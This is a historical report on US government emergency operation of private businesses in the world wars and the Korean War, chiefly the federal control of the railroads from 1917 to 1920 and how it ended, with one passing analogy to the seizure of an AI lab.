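# Wartime federal operation of American railroads and industry, and how it ended

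## What emergency operation is, and how it differs from ownership

Emergency operation is when the government temporarily runs a privately owned business, because of a war or another emergency, without taking title to it. Ohly's *Industrialists in olive drab* uses the phrase for the American takeovers of the Second World War. The United States government took possession of, or seized, private businesses in both world wars and again during the Korean War. It ran railroads, telegraph and telephone lines, arms factories, aircraft plants, coal mines, trucking companies, a mail-order retailer and, briefly, most of the country's steel mills. Nearly all of them went back to their owners. Justice Felix Frankfurter listed most of these seizures, with dates and legal grounds, in an appendix to his opinion in the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure case. Some on his list lasted two days, and others more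 than three years.

When the government runs a private business in an emergency, its control often does not end when the emergency does. Federal control of the railroads, which began in December 1917, outlasted the fighting by more than fifteen months. The Army returned an aircraft plant in July 1941, five months before the United States entered the war that the plant was supplying. A president who took over a frontier AI lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, would also face the question of what ends government control, and the record of American seizures is probably the closest precedent.

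### Regulating, compelling, operating, owning

Governments often control firms in wartime without running them. Regulation can severely restrict what owners may do, but it leaves them in possession. In 1942 the War Production Board, which allocated materials to American industry, ordered non-essential gold mines to stop work so that their equipment and manpower could go to the war. By the U.S. Supreme Court's later account, the government never occupied, used or took physical possession of the mines.

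A compulsory order requires a firm to make a particular thing for the government and put it ahead of other customers' work. A firm that complies keeps its plant and managers. Under the National Defense Act of 1916, the president could seize a plant if its owner refused to give a government order precedence. After the Federal Enameling & Stamping Company of McKees Rocks, Pennsylvania, failed to fill a compulsory order in 1918, the War Department held its plant from September 23 to December 13. Today, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 also lets presidents issue compulsory orders.

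In emergency operation, the government takes possession of a business. When it took over a group of trucking companies during the Second World War, the owners kept title to the trucks and other assets, and the government's possession was "not exclusive". These terms are recorded in a later tax case, *Midwest Motor Express v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. Control was to end when the official in charge decided that it was "no longer necessary for the successful prosecution of the war".

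Ownership means that the government holds title and does not have to give the property back. Frankfurter's list has one example, which was part of a larger seizure. From January 1944 to March 1945, the Navy's appointees ran the York Safe & Lock Company of York, Pennsylvania, which had fallen behind on deliveries. The government condemned part of the property, acquiring it by legal compulsion, and transferred that part to another firm, Blaw-Knox.

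Some people in the 1940s worried that emergency operation differed from ownership only in being temporary. At a Senate hearing on the bill that became the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, Senator Burton asked a union witness, "If this would continue forever, it might mean the nationalization of industry?" The witness asked him to consider it on a temporary basis, but still objected to it. Lawyers continued the argument after the war. In *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes*, Willcox and Landis (1948) defended temporary seizure as less hostile to private enterprise than nationalization or compulsory arbitration, since management and labor could keep bargaining while the government held the plant. They were answering a committee of New York lawyers who feared that peacetime seizure of key industries would end in "complete regimentation of our economy". Both sides were arguing about a power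 that was supposed to be temporary, so their disagreement depended on how reliably seizures ended.

### Possession and title

On paper, a wartime seizure order transferred nearly everything except title. In the standard form that Willcox and Landis reproduce, the president authorized an official, usually the Secretary of War or of the Navy, to take possession of a plant, operate it in any manner he thought necessary for the war, exercise the company's contractual rights, and hire whomever he needed. In practice, the same managers often kept their jobs, and Willcox and Landis thought that seizure in wartime had usually been "little more than a formal gesture". The lower court in *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* recorded that the coal company's president served as the government's operating manager through three separate periods of possession.

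The Supreme Court rejected the miners' union's argument that the government's role in running the soft-coal mines was mostly fictional. It treated the mines as government facilities "in as complete a sense as if the Government held full title and ownership", and repeated those words in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), which made the government bear a seized mine's operating losses. But a seizure could be too limited to require compensation. President Wilson's 1917 railroad proclamation was broad enough to cover the small Marion & Rye Valley Railway, but the federal railroad administration never took over the line or dealt with it specifically, and the company ran it as before. In *Marion & Rye Valley Ry. Co. v. United States* (1926), the company recovered nothing because it had lost nothing of value.

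Who holds title affects how government operation ends. An owner who has lost only possession can resume business when the officials leave. The government does not have to find a buyer, agree on a price or charter a new company, as it would to dispose of property it owned.

### Why a temporary taking costs a rent

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property "for public use, without just compensation". It covers possession as well as title. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in the steel case that a permanent taking of an industry would be nationalization and a temporary one is not, but that the government must pay for the time it holds a plant, even if that is only a week or a month.

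How much the government must pay is harder to settle, because the owner gets the property back. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army took over a family-owned laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and used it to wash for military personnel until March 1946. It kept most of the 180 employees and retained one of the owning brothers as operating manager. The company wanted the difference between the plant's market value when the Army arrived and its value when the Army left. The Court rejected that measure because everyone had known that the taking was temporary, and if the market value had held steady, the owner would have received nothing for more than three years without its plant. Instead, the Court held that the company was owed the rent a tenant would probably have paid in a free bargain. A jury had set this at $70,000 a year,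 or $252,000 in all, and added $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear. The Court let both sums stand.

The laundry had also lost its customers. When the government buys a business's site for good, the business can usually move and keep its customers, so the government pays only for the land and buildings. Kimball could not move, because the Army had its plant and intended to give it back. The Court held that the government must pay whatever the customer connections would have been worth to someone taking them over for the same period, and it sent the case back for the trial court to determine that value, if any. It did not allow compensation for an owner's special attachment to the property or for the property's special usefulness to the government. Owners must also bear losses from regulation under the government's general police power, as part of what the Court called "the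 burden of common citizenship".

The U.S. Supreme Court also used the comparison with rent in a tax case. A trucking company had received the fair rental value of facilities that the government controlled during the war, and the Court ruled that the money was ordinary income, as rent would be, rather than the proceeds of a forced sale.

Under several statutes of 1917 and 1918, the president, rather than a jury, first set the compensation, and an owner who thought it too low could take part of it at once and sue for the rest. That part was 50 percent under the Navy's emergency fund law and 75 percent under the shipbuilding, food and fuel, and telegraph laws. For the railroads, Congress wrote a formula, the standard return, which tied each company's yearly payment to its prewar earnings.

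### Strikes and failing systems

Presidents seized businesses for different reasons, and the reason usually determined how soon the owners got them back. In December 1917 the problem was the railroad system as a whole. Frankfurter's list cites congestion and ineffective operation, along with labor difficulties. The government took over the lines to run them as one system, and that purpose had no natural end point.

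In most seizures of the 1940s, the president had the narrower aim of keeping production going after a strike had stopped a war plant or an employer had rejected the terms that a federal labor board recommended. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, count more than four dozen seizures in labor disputes during the Second World War. According to a 1947 article that Willcox and Landis quote, wartime strikers went back to work under government possession in every case but one, the anthracite miners of 1945, although no law compelled them to. Once the two sides settled, the government had little reason to stay. For example, it held an electric company in Cleveland for two days in January 1945.

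This worked less well when the employer was the one holding out. Montgomery Ward, the mail-order retailer, again refused to cooperate as soon as the government left in May 1944. The government seized the company a second time that December and kept control until after the war.

Frankfurter found only eight seizures of the Second World War period that did not involve labor disputes. Most concerned bad management, late deliveries or excessive costs. Several lasted for the rest of the war, since there was no labor settlement to end them. But Brewster Aeronautical, an aircraft maker that had missed its delivery schedules, received a new board and new officers and was back in private hands in about a month.

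### The main episodes

The dates and legal grounds below come from Frankfurter's list, except those for the second Montgomery Ward seizure, which come from Waxman and Weitzman, and those for the steel mills, which come from the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*.

| What the government took | Dates | Legal basis | What ended control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Dec. 28, 1917 – Mar. 1, 1920 | Army Appropriations Act of 1916; war resolutions of 1917 | Transportation Act of 1920 |
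| Telegraph and telephone lines | July 1918 – July 31, 1919 | Joint resolution of July 16, 1918 | Repeal of the resolution |
| Smith & Wesson arms factory | Sept. 13, 1918 – Jan. 31, 1919 | Wartime statutes, none named in the order | Return after the armistice |
| North American Aviation, Inglewood plant | June 9 – July 2, 1941 | No statute cited | Agreement on wages and union membership |
| Brewster Aeronautical | Apr. 18 – May 20, 1942 | No statute cited | New board and officers |
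| Coal mines | May 1943 – June 21, 1944, with a gap in October | No statute cited at first; then War Labor Disputes Act | Agreement on wages and hours |
| Railroads | Dec. 1943 – Jan. 18, 1944 | Army Appropriations Act of 1916 | President's wage compromise |
| Los Angeles Shipbuilding & Drydock | Dec. 8, 1943 – Aug. 25, 1945 | Selective Training and Service Act of 1940 | End of the war |
| Montgomery Ward, Chicago | Apr. 25 – May 9, 1944 | No statute cited in the order | Withdrawal after public criticism |
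| Montgomery Ward, nine cities | Dec. 1944 – Oct. 18, 1945 | War Labor Disputes Act; 1940 act | End of the war |
| Railroads | May 17 – May 26, 1946 | 1940 act as amended; 1916 act | President's wage compromise |
| Soft-coal mines | May 21, 1946 – June 30, 1947 | 1940 act as amended | Expiry of the power to operate |
| Railroads | May 10 – July 9, 1948 | Army Appropriations Act of 1916 | Wage agreement |
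| Railroads | Aug. 27, 1950 – May 23, 1952 | Army Appropriations Act of 1916 | Wage agreement |
| Steel mills | Apr. 8 – June 2, 1952 | No statute | Supreme Court ruling |

### Five questions for every episode

Two seizures with the same legal wording could differ in almost everything else, so each one needs the same five questions.

- What power did the president use? The 1916 act behind most of the railroad seizures had no expiry date. The War Labor Disputes Act did, and some orders rested on no statute at all.
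- Who managed the business? It might be the company's own president, a naval appointee, or a rival firm, as when Todd Shipyard ran Los Angeles Shipbuilding. At Smith & Wesson it was a corporation that the government owned.
- What did the government pay the owners, and who fixed the amount?
- What ended government control? Congress sometimes wrote the answer in advance. Under the food and fuel law of 1917 the president had to return a plant once its operation was no longer essential to national security or defense, and under the 1943 act he had 60 days from the point at which the plant regained its "productive efficiency".
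- What remained after the return? Managers usually kept the changes in pay and working conditions that came in during a seizure. Some dropped them when the officials left, and at Hughes Tool in Houston the new rule on union membership lasted only as long as the government did.

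## Taking over the railroads and running them, 1916–1919

At the end of 1916 the United States had 2,905 railroad companies. McAdoo (1918), in *Report to the President*, classed 185 of them as major systems, and most of the others ran short branch lines or served a single factory. The companies spent most of a year trying to run their lines together voluntarily. Then, in December 1917, William G. McAdoo, the secretary of the treasury, also became director general of railroads and ran the lines for the government.

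### Why voluntary coordination failed in 1917

On April 11, 1917, five days after Congress declared war on Germany, nearly 700 railroad executives met in Washington. They pledged to run their lines as one continental system until the war ended and to set aside "their merely individual and competitive activities". They gave executive authority to a committee of five company heads, the Railroads' War Board, led by Fairfax Harrison of the Southern Railway.

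The Princeton economist Frank Haigh Dixon thought the board had done well with the powers it had. His *Railroads and Government* (1922) reports that by December the railroads had moved 1,867,248 soldiers, mostly over single track. The board cut passenger service by about 25 million train-miles a year, which freed locomotives and track for freight. It persuaded shippers to load cars to 10 percent above their marked capacity and pooled box cars so that any railroad could use them.

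Each company still kept its own customers and handled its own business as far as it could. A railroad that sent freight over a rival's less crowded line lost the revenue, and the Interstate Commerce Act prohibited the two from pooling earnings. Any agreement that restrained competition also risked violating the antitrust law. Congress did not suspend either law for the railroads. The Department of Justice watched the railroads throughout 1917 and inquired into how far their agreements went.

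The government's own shipping orders made the congestion worse. In August 1917 Congress let the president order railroads to give preference to traffic essential to national defense. The official in charge, Robert S. Lovett of the Union Pacific, had issued only two such orders by mid-November, but army, navy and other officials of every rank were attaching priority tags to their own shipments. At times more than 80 percent of the freight on the rails had priority, so yardmasters could no longer tell from the tags which cars to move first.

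Most of this freight was heading for a few Atlantic ports. Exporters sent goods to their usual port whether or not a ship was waiting. Sellers on foreign contracts had little reason to hold goods back, because they usually received their money as soon as the goods were on a railroad car. The Army and Navy had also taken many of the coastal ships that normally carried part of the traffic. Then a severe winter blocked the terminals. By the end of December, according to McAdoo, the eastern lines held about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal. There was no such congestion west of Chicago.

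On November 24 the War Board ordered the eastern railroads to pool all their facilities and run as a unit, regardless of ownership. Dixon found it "amazing" that the board had waited seven months to do what the companies had promised in April, and he took the delay as proof that private managers would not truly cooperate for war purposes. But he also thought the companies might have handled the traffic fairly well if Congress had suspended the antitrust law and the government had encouraged them. The two judgments are hard to reconcile, because the legal risk was one of the reasons the board moved slowly.

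The companies had more trouble with money and labor, which relief from the antitrust law would not have fixed. The railroads needed new equipment and could not pay for it from earnings. To raise capital, they would have had to compete with government war bonds for investors' savings. They were also losing workers to munitions plants, and on December 1 two of the four train-crew unions, known as the brotherhoods, asked nearly every railroad in the country for raises of about 40 percent.

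### One sentence from 1916

Congress gave President Wilson the power to take over the railroads in a single sentence of the Army Appropriations Act of August 29, 1916. In time of war, the president, acting through the secretary of war, could "take possession and assume control of any system or systems of transportation". He could use them for troops and war material, excluding other traffic as far as necessary, or for "such other purposes connected with the emergency as may be needful or desirable". The full sentence is in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919), a collection of the laws and orders behind federal control.

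The 1916 provision that let the president take over the railroads had no rules on what to pay the owners, how to maintain the property, or when to return it. It also had no expiry date, so later presidents could use it again.

Wilson signed the proclamation on December 26, 1917. It took effect at noon on December 28, although for accounting purposes federal control began at midnight on December 31. He took every railroad in the continental United States, along with terminals, sleeping cars, grain elevators, warehouses, the telegraph and telephone lines that served the railroads, and the coastal and inland shipping that the railroads owned or controlled. He left out street railways and the electric lines between cities.

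At first very little changed. Company directors and officers were to keep running their lines as usual, under the companies' names, until McAdoo ordered otherwise. Existing federal and state regulations also stayed in force until he overrode them. Under the proclamation, he was to negotiate with each company for a yearly payment based on its average net operating income over the three years to June 30, 1917. Meanwhile the companies could keep paying regular dividends and interest.

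In a statement to the public, Wilson praised the War Board but argued that it had lacked the power to do what was necessary. Running the lines as one system meant that some companies would lose earnings to others, and the board had no way to compensate them. Several roads had already suffered for obeying its orders. Wilson also wanted one authority over both railroad and government borrowing, which was a reason to choose the treasury secretary. He promised investors that he would ask Congress to guarantee the upkeep of the property and an income equal to the three-year average.

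### What the owners received

Wilson signed the Federal Control Act on March 21, 1918, nearly three months after the takeover. Section 1 authorized him to sign an agreement with each railroad guaranteeing it a yearly sum as just compensation (U.S. Congress, 1918). This sum, called the standard return, could not exceed the company's average annual railway operating income for the three years ending June 30, 1917. Railway operating income is revenue minus operating expenses and taxes, adjusted for the rents a railroad pays and receives for cars and shared facilities. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railroads, calculated the average, and its figure was final for the purposes of the agreement.

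Suppose a railroad had operating income of $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in the three years. The average is $30 million divided by three, so the company could receive at most $10 million for each year of federal control. If it signed for the full amount, the payment did not depend on how the line did under the government:

| Operating income under the government | Company receives | Result for the government |
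|---|---|---|
| $7 million | $10 million | Loses $3 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | Breaks even |
| $13 million | $10 million | Keeps $3 million |

The Treasury covered any shortfall, and any surplus remained "the property of the United States". A company still had to pay its bondholders and its wartime federal taxes out of the $10 million. That sum was also fixed in dollars, while wholesale prices more than doubled from 1915 to 1919.

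For most companies this was a good bargain, because most lines earned less than the standard return. Of 203 railroads in Bureau of Railway Economics figures that Dixon cites, 76 earned more than their standard return in 1918 and only 44 did in 1919. The Southern Railway was one of the exceptions. It had invested heavily before the war, but the improvements began to pay only after the government took over the line. The three-year average did not reflect those gains, so the company refused to sign. Congress had allowed the president to agree to a different amount where recent investment, bankruptcy or other unusual conditions made the average "plainly inequitable".

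Whether the average was fair overall depended on whether 1915 to 1917 were normal years. Critics denounced the payments as far too generous. Dixon pointed out that the period included both one of the poorest years in a decade and the best in railroad history, with operating income $300 million higher in 1916 than in 1915. He also noted that the American companies would have received almost exactly the same amount under the British arrangement, in which the government guaranteed each railway the net income of its last full year before the takeover. He judged the bargain fair to both sides.

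Under section 4, a company that paid for improvements with the president's approval earned a return on their cost in addition to the basic payment. Under section 5, a company needed the president's approval to raise its dividend above the regular rate of the three base years, or to pay any dividend if it had paid no regular one in those years.

### What happened without an agreement

Under section 2 the president could pay a railroad that had not signed an agreement as much as 90 percent of its estimated compensation. In the example above, that is $9 million a year on an estimate of $10 million. If the final figure was $10 million, the government owed the remaining $1 million with 6 percent interest. If it was $8.5 million, the company had to return $500,000, also with 6 percent interest. A company that accepted any of this money accepted every other provision of the act.

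Under Section 3, either side could take a dispute over the amount to a board of three referees appointed by the Interstate Commerce Commission. The board could summon witnesses and inspect the property, and it reported a figure to the president, who could then sign an agreement for that amount or less. If the two sides still disagreed, either could go to the Court of Claims, the federal court for money claims against the government. The court accepted the referees' report as correct unless other evidence rebutted it. The government kept running the railroads in the meantime, so a dispute over price could not delay the takeover.

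Negotiating a standard contract took until late October 1918, weeks before the Armistice. The companies' most persistent demand was the right to sue, once federal control ended, over business the government had diverted to other lines. McAdoo refused, on the solicitor general's advice that Congress had meant the standard return to cover such losses. More than thirty years later, the owners of the Kimball laundry in Omaha won a hearing on a similar question about lost customers.

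According to Dixon, 161 large railroads signed contracts totaling $812.5 million a year. Another 57 large railroads and terminal companies never signed. Counting all the property it used, with or without a contract, the government's rent came to about $945 million a year.

### Repairs, the revolving fund and the end date

Every agreement had to require the government to return the railroad in "substantially as good repair" and with substantially as complete equipment as at the start of federal control. Under the standard contract, the director general met this duty if he spent as much on upkeep each year as the company had averaged in the three base years, adjusted for changes in labor and material costs and in how heavily he used the line. Congress also let the government recover the cost of improvements that benefited the company rather than the war effort, for example by deducting it from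 the standard return.

In section 6 Congress appropriated $500 million as a revolving fund, which operating income could replenish. The president could use it for the expenses of federal control, for compensation, and for cars, locomotives and terminals. He could also order a railroad to build something for war purposes and lend it the money at interest. If the company claimed a loss from the work, the referees and the Court of Claims could decide that claim too. Section 7 allowed the government to buy a railroad's new bonds or shares. The owners kept title, but they came to depend on the Treasury for capital. In the first seven months McAdoo's finance division advanced the companies about $204 million, including nearly $44 million to the New York, New Haven & Hartford for debts that had come due.

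Section 14 set a time limit, which the 1916 sentence had lacked. Federal control would last for the war and "a reasonable time thereafter", but it had to end within 21 months after the president proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of a peace treaty. The president could release the railroads sooner. Until July 1, 1918, he could release any line he did not need. After that he could release a single railroad only if its owners agreed, although he could still release all of them at once at any time. A company's right to compensation stopped on the day of release.

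Some owners did not want to be released from federal control. On June 29, 1918, two days before the deadline, the government gave up control of 2,161 short lines, including factory railroads, electric lines and switching companies. Many of the independent lines depended for nearly all their traffic on larger railroads, which the government still controlled, and it could send that freight another way. McAdoo offered the short lines a contract that promised them a fair share of joint rates and a supply of cars. By the end of 1919, 134 of about 800 had signed it. Most of the others thought they could not enforce it against the government.

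Congress also tried to keep the arrangement from determining what happened after the war. It described the act in section 16 as "emergency legislation enacted to meet conditions growing out of war" and provided that nothing in it was to express or prejudice future policy on the ownership, control or regulation of railroads.

### The people in charge

In a proclamation dated March 29, 1918, Wilson delegated to McAdoo the powers Congress had just given the president, including the power to settle compensation with each company (*Proclamations*, 1918). McAdoo had by then set up the United States Railroad Administration in Washington, with separate divisions for operation, traffic, finance, labor, capital spending, and public service and accounting. His assistant, Walker D. Hines, succeeded McAdoo as director general when he left at the end of 1918.

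The managers came mostly from the industry. McAdoo divided the country into seven regions and put an experienced railroad executive over each. Hale Holden, who had been president of the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy and one of the five members of the War Board, ran the region between Chicago and California. Lovett, the former priority director, took charge of capital spending. W. S. Carter, head of the locomotive firemen's brotherhood, led the labor division. Federal managers under the regional directors ran single railroads or groups of lines, and many of them were the railroads' own presidents.

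The federal directors and managers had to give up their company positions, and McAdoo told the officers who stayed with the companies that they had no part in government operation. He explained in his report that "no man can serve two masters". The company officers were to look after shareholders and creditors, while the federal managers answered only to him. Dixon notes that McAdoo sometimes passed over a railroad's president for a subordinate whose loyalty he trusted more. Dixon also gives him full credit for keeping politics out of the appointments.

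McAdoo told the public that the reorganization had reduced the number of senior officials from 2,325 to 1,925 and saved $4,614,889 a year in salaries. Dixon thought this was mostly bookkeeping. Most of the officers who left the government payroll kept drawing salaries from their companies, and the claimed saving was at most a tenth of one percent of operating expenses.

### One pool of cars, terminals and engines

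The regions let McAdoo route traffic in ways no company would have chosen. He split the Pennsylvania Railroad and the Baltimore & Ohio at the Ohio River and put their eastern and western halves in different regions. Fast through traffic between Chicago and the East could then take the more northerly lines, leaving the tracks around Pittsburgh to the heavy freight that started there.

The administration sent freight cars wherever it needed them, regardless of owner. Normally about half of a railroad's cars were on its own lines, but after a year of federal control only a little over a quarter were. Railroads also began sharing terminals. Baltimore & Ohio passengers from Washington, who had previously crossed the Hudson by ferry, now arrived at the Pennsylvania Railroad's station in Manhattan. In Chicago the administration had found as many as nineteen railroads switching cars for a single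 plant or district, only because they competed for its business.

The permit system addressed the port congestion of 1917. A railroad could not accept freight without a permit, and the administration issued one only if the receiver could unload the car without delay. For exports, a ship had to be almost certain to be ready. A seller could no longer fill a car, collect his money and leave the car standing in a yard. The system covered all War and Navy Department shipments and exports through every coast, and, during the war, domestic freight to New York, Philadelphia and Baltimore. Railroad executives saw its value, but shippers disliked it because it limited their right to send goods when they wanted.

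Some of the other savings were smaller than the administration suggested. McAdoo listed new freight routes that were hundreds of miles shorter than the old ones, such as one from Los Angeles to Dallas and Fort Worth that saved more than 500 miles. But according to Dixon, the administration itself estimated that the shorter routes saved less than 1 percent of the car-miles in any region. In the East, traffic crowded the direct lines until managers had to send some of it over longer routes again. Canceling duplicate passenger trains saved about 67 million train-miles a year, more than 10 percent of the national total, and travel still rose 8 percent from 1917 to 1918.

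The administration also bought equipment to common designs. American railroads reportedly had 2,023 styles of freight car and almost as many kinds of locomotive, so a car that broke down far from home often had to wait for parts. Engineers settled on twelve types of car and six types of locomotive, each in two weights. In 1918 the administration ordered 100,000 cars and 1,930 locomotives and assigned them to individual railroads, which were to pay for them. Many protested that the cars did not suit their traffic and that the companies were paying wartime prices for equipment that would soon be worth less. The purchases could not have done much for the war effort, because in early September 1918 McAdoo expected the builders to start delivering the cars that month, and the fighting ended in November.

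### Wages first, then rates

In November 1917, the railroad unions had agreed to consider any reasonable solution rather than stop the trains. After the government took over the railroads, it had to find one. McAdoo appointed a Railroad Wage Commission under Franklin K. Lane, which compared railroad pay with the rise in living costs. About 80 percent of railroad employees earned $100 a month or less. The commission recommended raises based on pay as of December 31, 1915, ranging from 43 percent for a worker earning $50 a month to almost nothing for one earning $250. Any raise since that date counted toward the total. A worker who had earned $50 would get $71.50, so if his company had already raised his pay to $60, he would gain another $11.50.

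McAdoo adopted most of this in an order of May 25, 1918, with back pay to January 1. He added a higher minimum for common laborers and extended the basic eight-hour day, which train crews had won in 1916, to all railroad workers. He also ordered that women and Black employees receive the same pay as white men for similar work. Railroads had not generally done this for Black workers. Soon afterward he granted larger increases to about 500,000 workers in the repair shops. Other groups received increases later, ending with the four brotherhoods in April 1919. The increases added an estimated $965 million a year to operating expenses.

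On the day of the wage order, McAdoo also announced higher rates, without holding public hearings. Freight rates rose by about 25 percent on June 25, and passenger fares rose to at least three cents a mile on June 10. Under section 10 of the Federal Control Act, the president could set new rates by filing them with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which could not suspend them. The commission could review a rate only afterward, if someone complained, and it had to take into account any certificate from the president that the government needed the money.

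The wage increases therefore applied to all of 1918, but the new rates to only about half of it. The railroads earned over $200 million less than the standard return that year, and the Treasury had to make up the difference. Dixon reports that Hines later claimed there would have been no shortfall before October 1919 if the new rates had been in force from January 1, 1918. That can be true only of the running total from the start of 1918, because the higher rates were in force throughout 1919 and that year's shortfall was nearly $400 million. Hines blamed the 1919 results on the coal and steel strikes and the slump in traffic after the Armistice.

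The administration chose not to raise rates again. Hines argued that another general increase would have disturbed business, given sellers an excuse to raise prices and made wage negotiations harder. By late 1919 he also thought that the companies would need an increase once they had the railroads back, and that the public should face only one. Average freight receipts per ton-mile in 1918 were only 18 percent above 1913, while wholesale prices had nearly doubled. Shippers therefore paid less than the service cost, and taxpayers covered the difference, more than $900 million over the 26 months of federal control.

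### State regulators and injured parties

The new rates applied to trips within a single state as well as to interstate traffic. State commissions had always regulated local rates, and several states sued. Shippers complained that the official who set the rates also decided disputes about them. In November 1918 Congress passed a bill to restore the Interstate Commerce Commission's power to suspend rates and to stop the president from raising local rates without the states' consent. Wilson vetoed it. He would accept the first change, but not state control over the income of a system the federal government was paying for.

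North Dakota took the dispute over rates furthest. Its supreme court ordered the railroads to charge only the local rates on file with the state's railroad commissioners. The state could cite section 15 of the Federal Control Act, which preserved the states' "lawful police regulations." In *Northern Pacific Railway Co. v. North Dakota* (June 1919), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the federal government. It held that Congress had used its war power to put the railroads under a single authority with the power to set rates, and that section 15 did not preserve state control of rates. The states could still regulate matters such as crossings and safety appliances, and Hines kept asking their commissions for advice on rates.

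Another part of section 10 left it unclear who had to pay when something went wrong on a railroad under federal control. It kept "carriers while under Federal control" subject to the ordinary liabilities of railroads. People could sue the carriers, which could not defend themselves by claiming to be part of the government, but no creditor could seize property under federal control to collect. Read plainly, this seemed to make each company answerable for accidents and debts on a line it no longer ran, while it received a fixed payment and could not choose the managers.

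In *Missouri Pacific Railroad Co. v. Ault* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a railroad company was not liable for claims arising from the government's operation of its railroad. A worker in Arkansas had lost his job during federal control and sued both the company and the director general for unpaid wages and for a penalty that Arkansas law imposed on railroads that were slow to pay discharged workers. Justice Louis Brandeis concluded that "carriers" in section 10 of the Federal Control Act meant the transportation systems the government was operating, not the corporations that owned them, so the company owed nothing. The director general, representing the government, had to pay the wages because Congress had agreed to ordinary suits over the running of the railroads. He did not have to pay the penalty because Congress had not agreed to let the states punish the government.

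### Did freight move better before the Armistice?

McAdoo reported in September 1918 that the 180,000 excess loaded cars on the eastern lines were gone. Export freight waiting at the North Atlantic ports fell from about 41,000 carloads on January 1 to about 28,000 by May 8. In April 1918 the large railroads carried 8.9 percent more ton-miles of freight than in April 1917 (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). Coal shipments were far below the previous year's level in January but above it every month from February through July.

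These were the administration's own figures, and the improvement had more than one cause. January was the worst month of an exceptionally hard winter, so some of the congestion would have cleared in the spring whoever ran the railroads. The railroads also had 5.1 percent more freight cars in service in April 1918 than a year earlier. Allowing for that, each car did only about 3.5 percent more work. McAdoo himself wrote that it was too early to measure the effect of his changes, many of which were less than two months old.

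The Bureau of Railway Economics compiled figures for all three years, which Dixon reprints:

| Yearly average | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per freight car per day | 26.1 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| Tons per car | 27.0 | 29.1 | 27.8 |

Freight cars carried heavier loads on average in 1918 than in 1917 but covered fewer miles a day. They averaged only 18.3 miles a day in January 1918, and their daily mileage stayed below that of the same month in the previous year until September. If cars ran loaded for the same share of their mileage in both years, the averages for load and daily mileage imply that each car did about 3 percent more work in 1918, close to the gain in McAdoo's April figures. This small gain came entirely from heavier loading, which the War Board had begun campaigning for in 1917. Dixon credited the Board with that campaign.

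Averages for the whole country may understate what the government achieved, since the trouble in 1917 was congestion in the East. The best evidence for federal control is probably that the eastern ports did not become blocked again, even though the railroads were carrying heavy exports and more troops than in 1917. Dixon believed that the permit system alone had made this possible. The War Board was starting to set up a central authority over traffic when Wilson acted, but unlike the government, it could not have refused a shipper's freight or compensated a railroad for lost business. Dixon judged the first year of federal control necessary and, on the whole, successful.

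He thought much less of the second year. After the Armistice, shippers and travelers wanted their old services back, and the administration gave way. It abolished the limits on where coal could be shipped in February 1919 and soon dropped its plan to send small shipments only on fixed days. By the end of June it had restored more than 11 million train-miles of passenger service. Experienced executives returned to their companies, and less able men took their places. The administration ordered no cars or locomotives in 1919, because nobody knew when federal control would end.

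## How the railroads were returned, 1918–1920

When the fighting stopped in November 1918, the government had run the railroads for less than eleven months, and nobody had decided how to return them. President Wilson admitted in his annual message to Congress that December that he had no solution. According to Dixon, Wilson had concluded only that returning the lines to their prewar conditions unchanged would be a disservice to the country and to the owners. Wilson left the rest to Congress, which did not finish a law until the last week of February 1920.

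### A deadline tied to the peace treaty

The 21-month limit in the Federal Control Act ran only from the ratification of a peace treaty, which required the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919 and again in March 1920, and the United States did not make a separate peace with Germany until 1921. If the 21 months had run from that peace, federal control could lawfully have lasted into 1923. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* describes the limit as a guarantee that the railroads would return to private control, but the limit set no fixed date for that return.

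The people running the railroads therefore had no date to plan by. In *Public Ownership of Railroads*, his statement to a Senate committee, Todd (1919) reported that both McAdoo and his successor, Hines, wanted Congress to choose between two courses, either of which would have fixed a date: extending federal control to January 1, 1924, or returning the lines to the companies almost at once.

Wilson set the return date himself, since he did not have to wait for the legal limit on federal control. In May 1919 he told Congress that he would release the railroads at the end of the calendar year. That gave Congress about seven months to write any new rules it wanted in place when the companies took over.

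### McAdoo's request for five more years

McAdoo made his proposal in December 1918, shortly before he left office. His main argument concerned investment. Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*, which reprints part of an article from January 1919, puts spending on railroad improvements in 1918, up to the Armistice, at about $600 million. The government had the authority to order that spending because the war made it necessary. McAdoo thought that in peacetime the government could hardly plan improvements for the whole system unless the companies cooperated, and that even if they did, 21 months was too short to draw up and carry out such a plan.

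Dixon summarizes McAdoo's other reasons for extending federal control by five years. The extension would keep the railroads out of the 1920 election campaign and reassure officers and workers who did not know whom they would be working for. The companies could raise capital on the government's credit. Above all, Congress would learn whether unified operation was worth keeping in peacetime, which it could not learn from wartime operation. Dixon took this to be McAdoo's real reason and had some sympathy with it. He thought five years would have forced the companies into joint projects that their executives would otherwise block out of jealousy, indifference or conservatism.

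Dixon thought McAdoo's proposal would have led to government ownership, whether or not McAdoo intended that. Each company would have kept receiving a fixed payment however well or badly its line was run, so no one would have had much reason to control expenses. Cars would have stayed scattered across the country, workers would have lost any attachment to their companies, and the companies' debts to the government for improvements would have grown. Dixon expected that after five years the companies would be unable to repay those debts or reassemble their separate systems, and that the obvious remedy would be for the government to take ownership.

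McAdoo apparently disagreed, since the subheading of the 1919 article reported that he expected the extension to lead to private ownership. Supporters of public ownership agreed with Dixon. Todd, president of the Public Ownership League of America, told the senators that the five-year request was "practically an argument for Government ownership". This agreement probably harmed McAdoo's proposal more than any of its details did.

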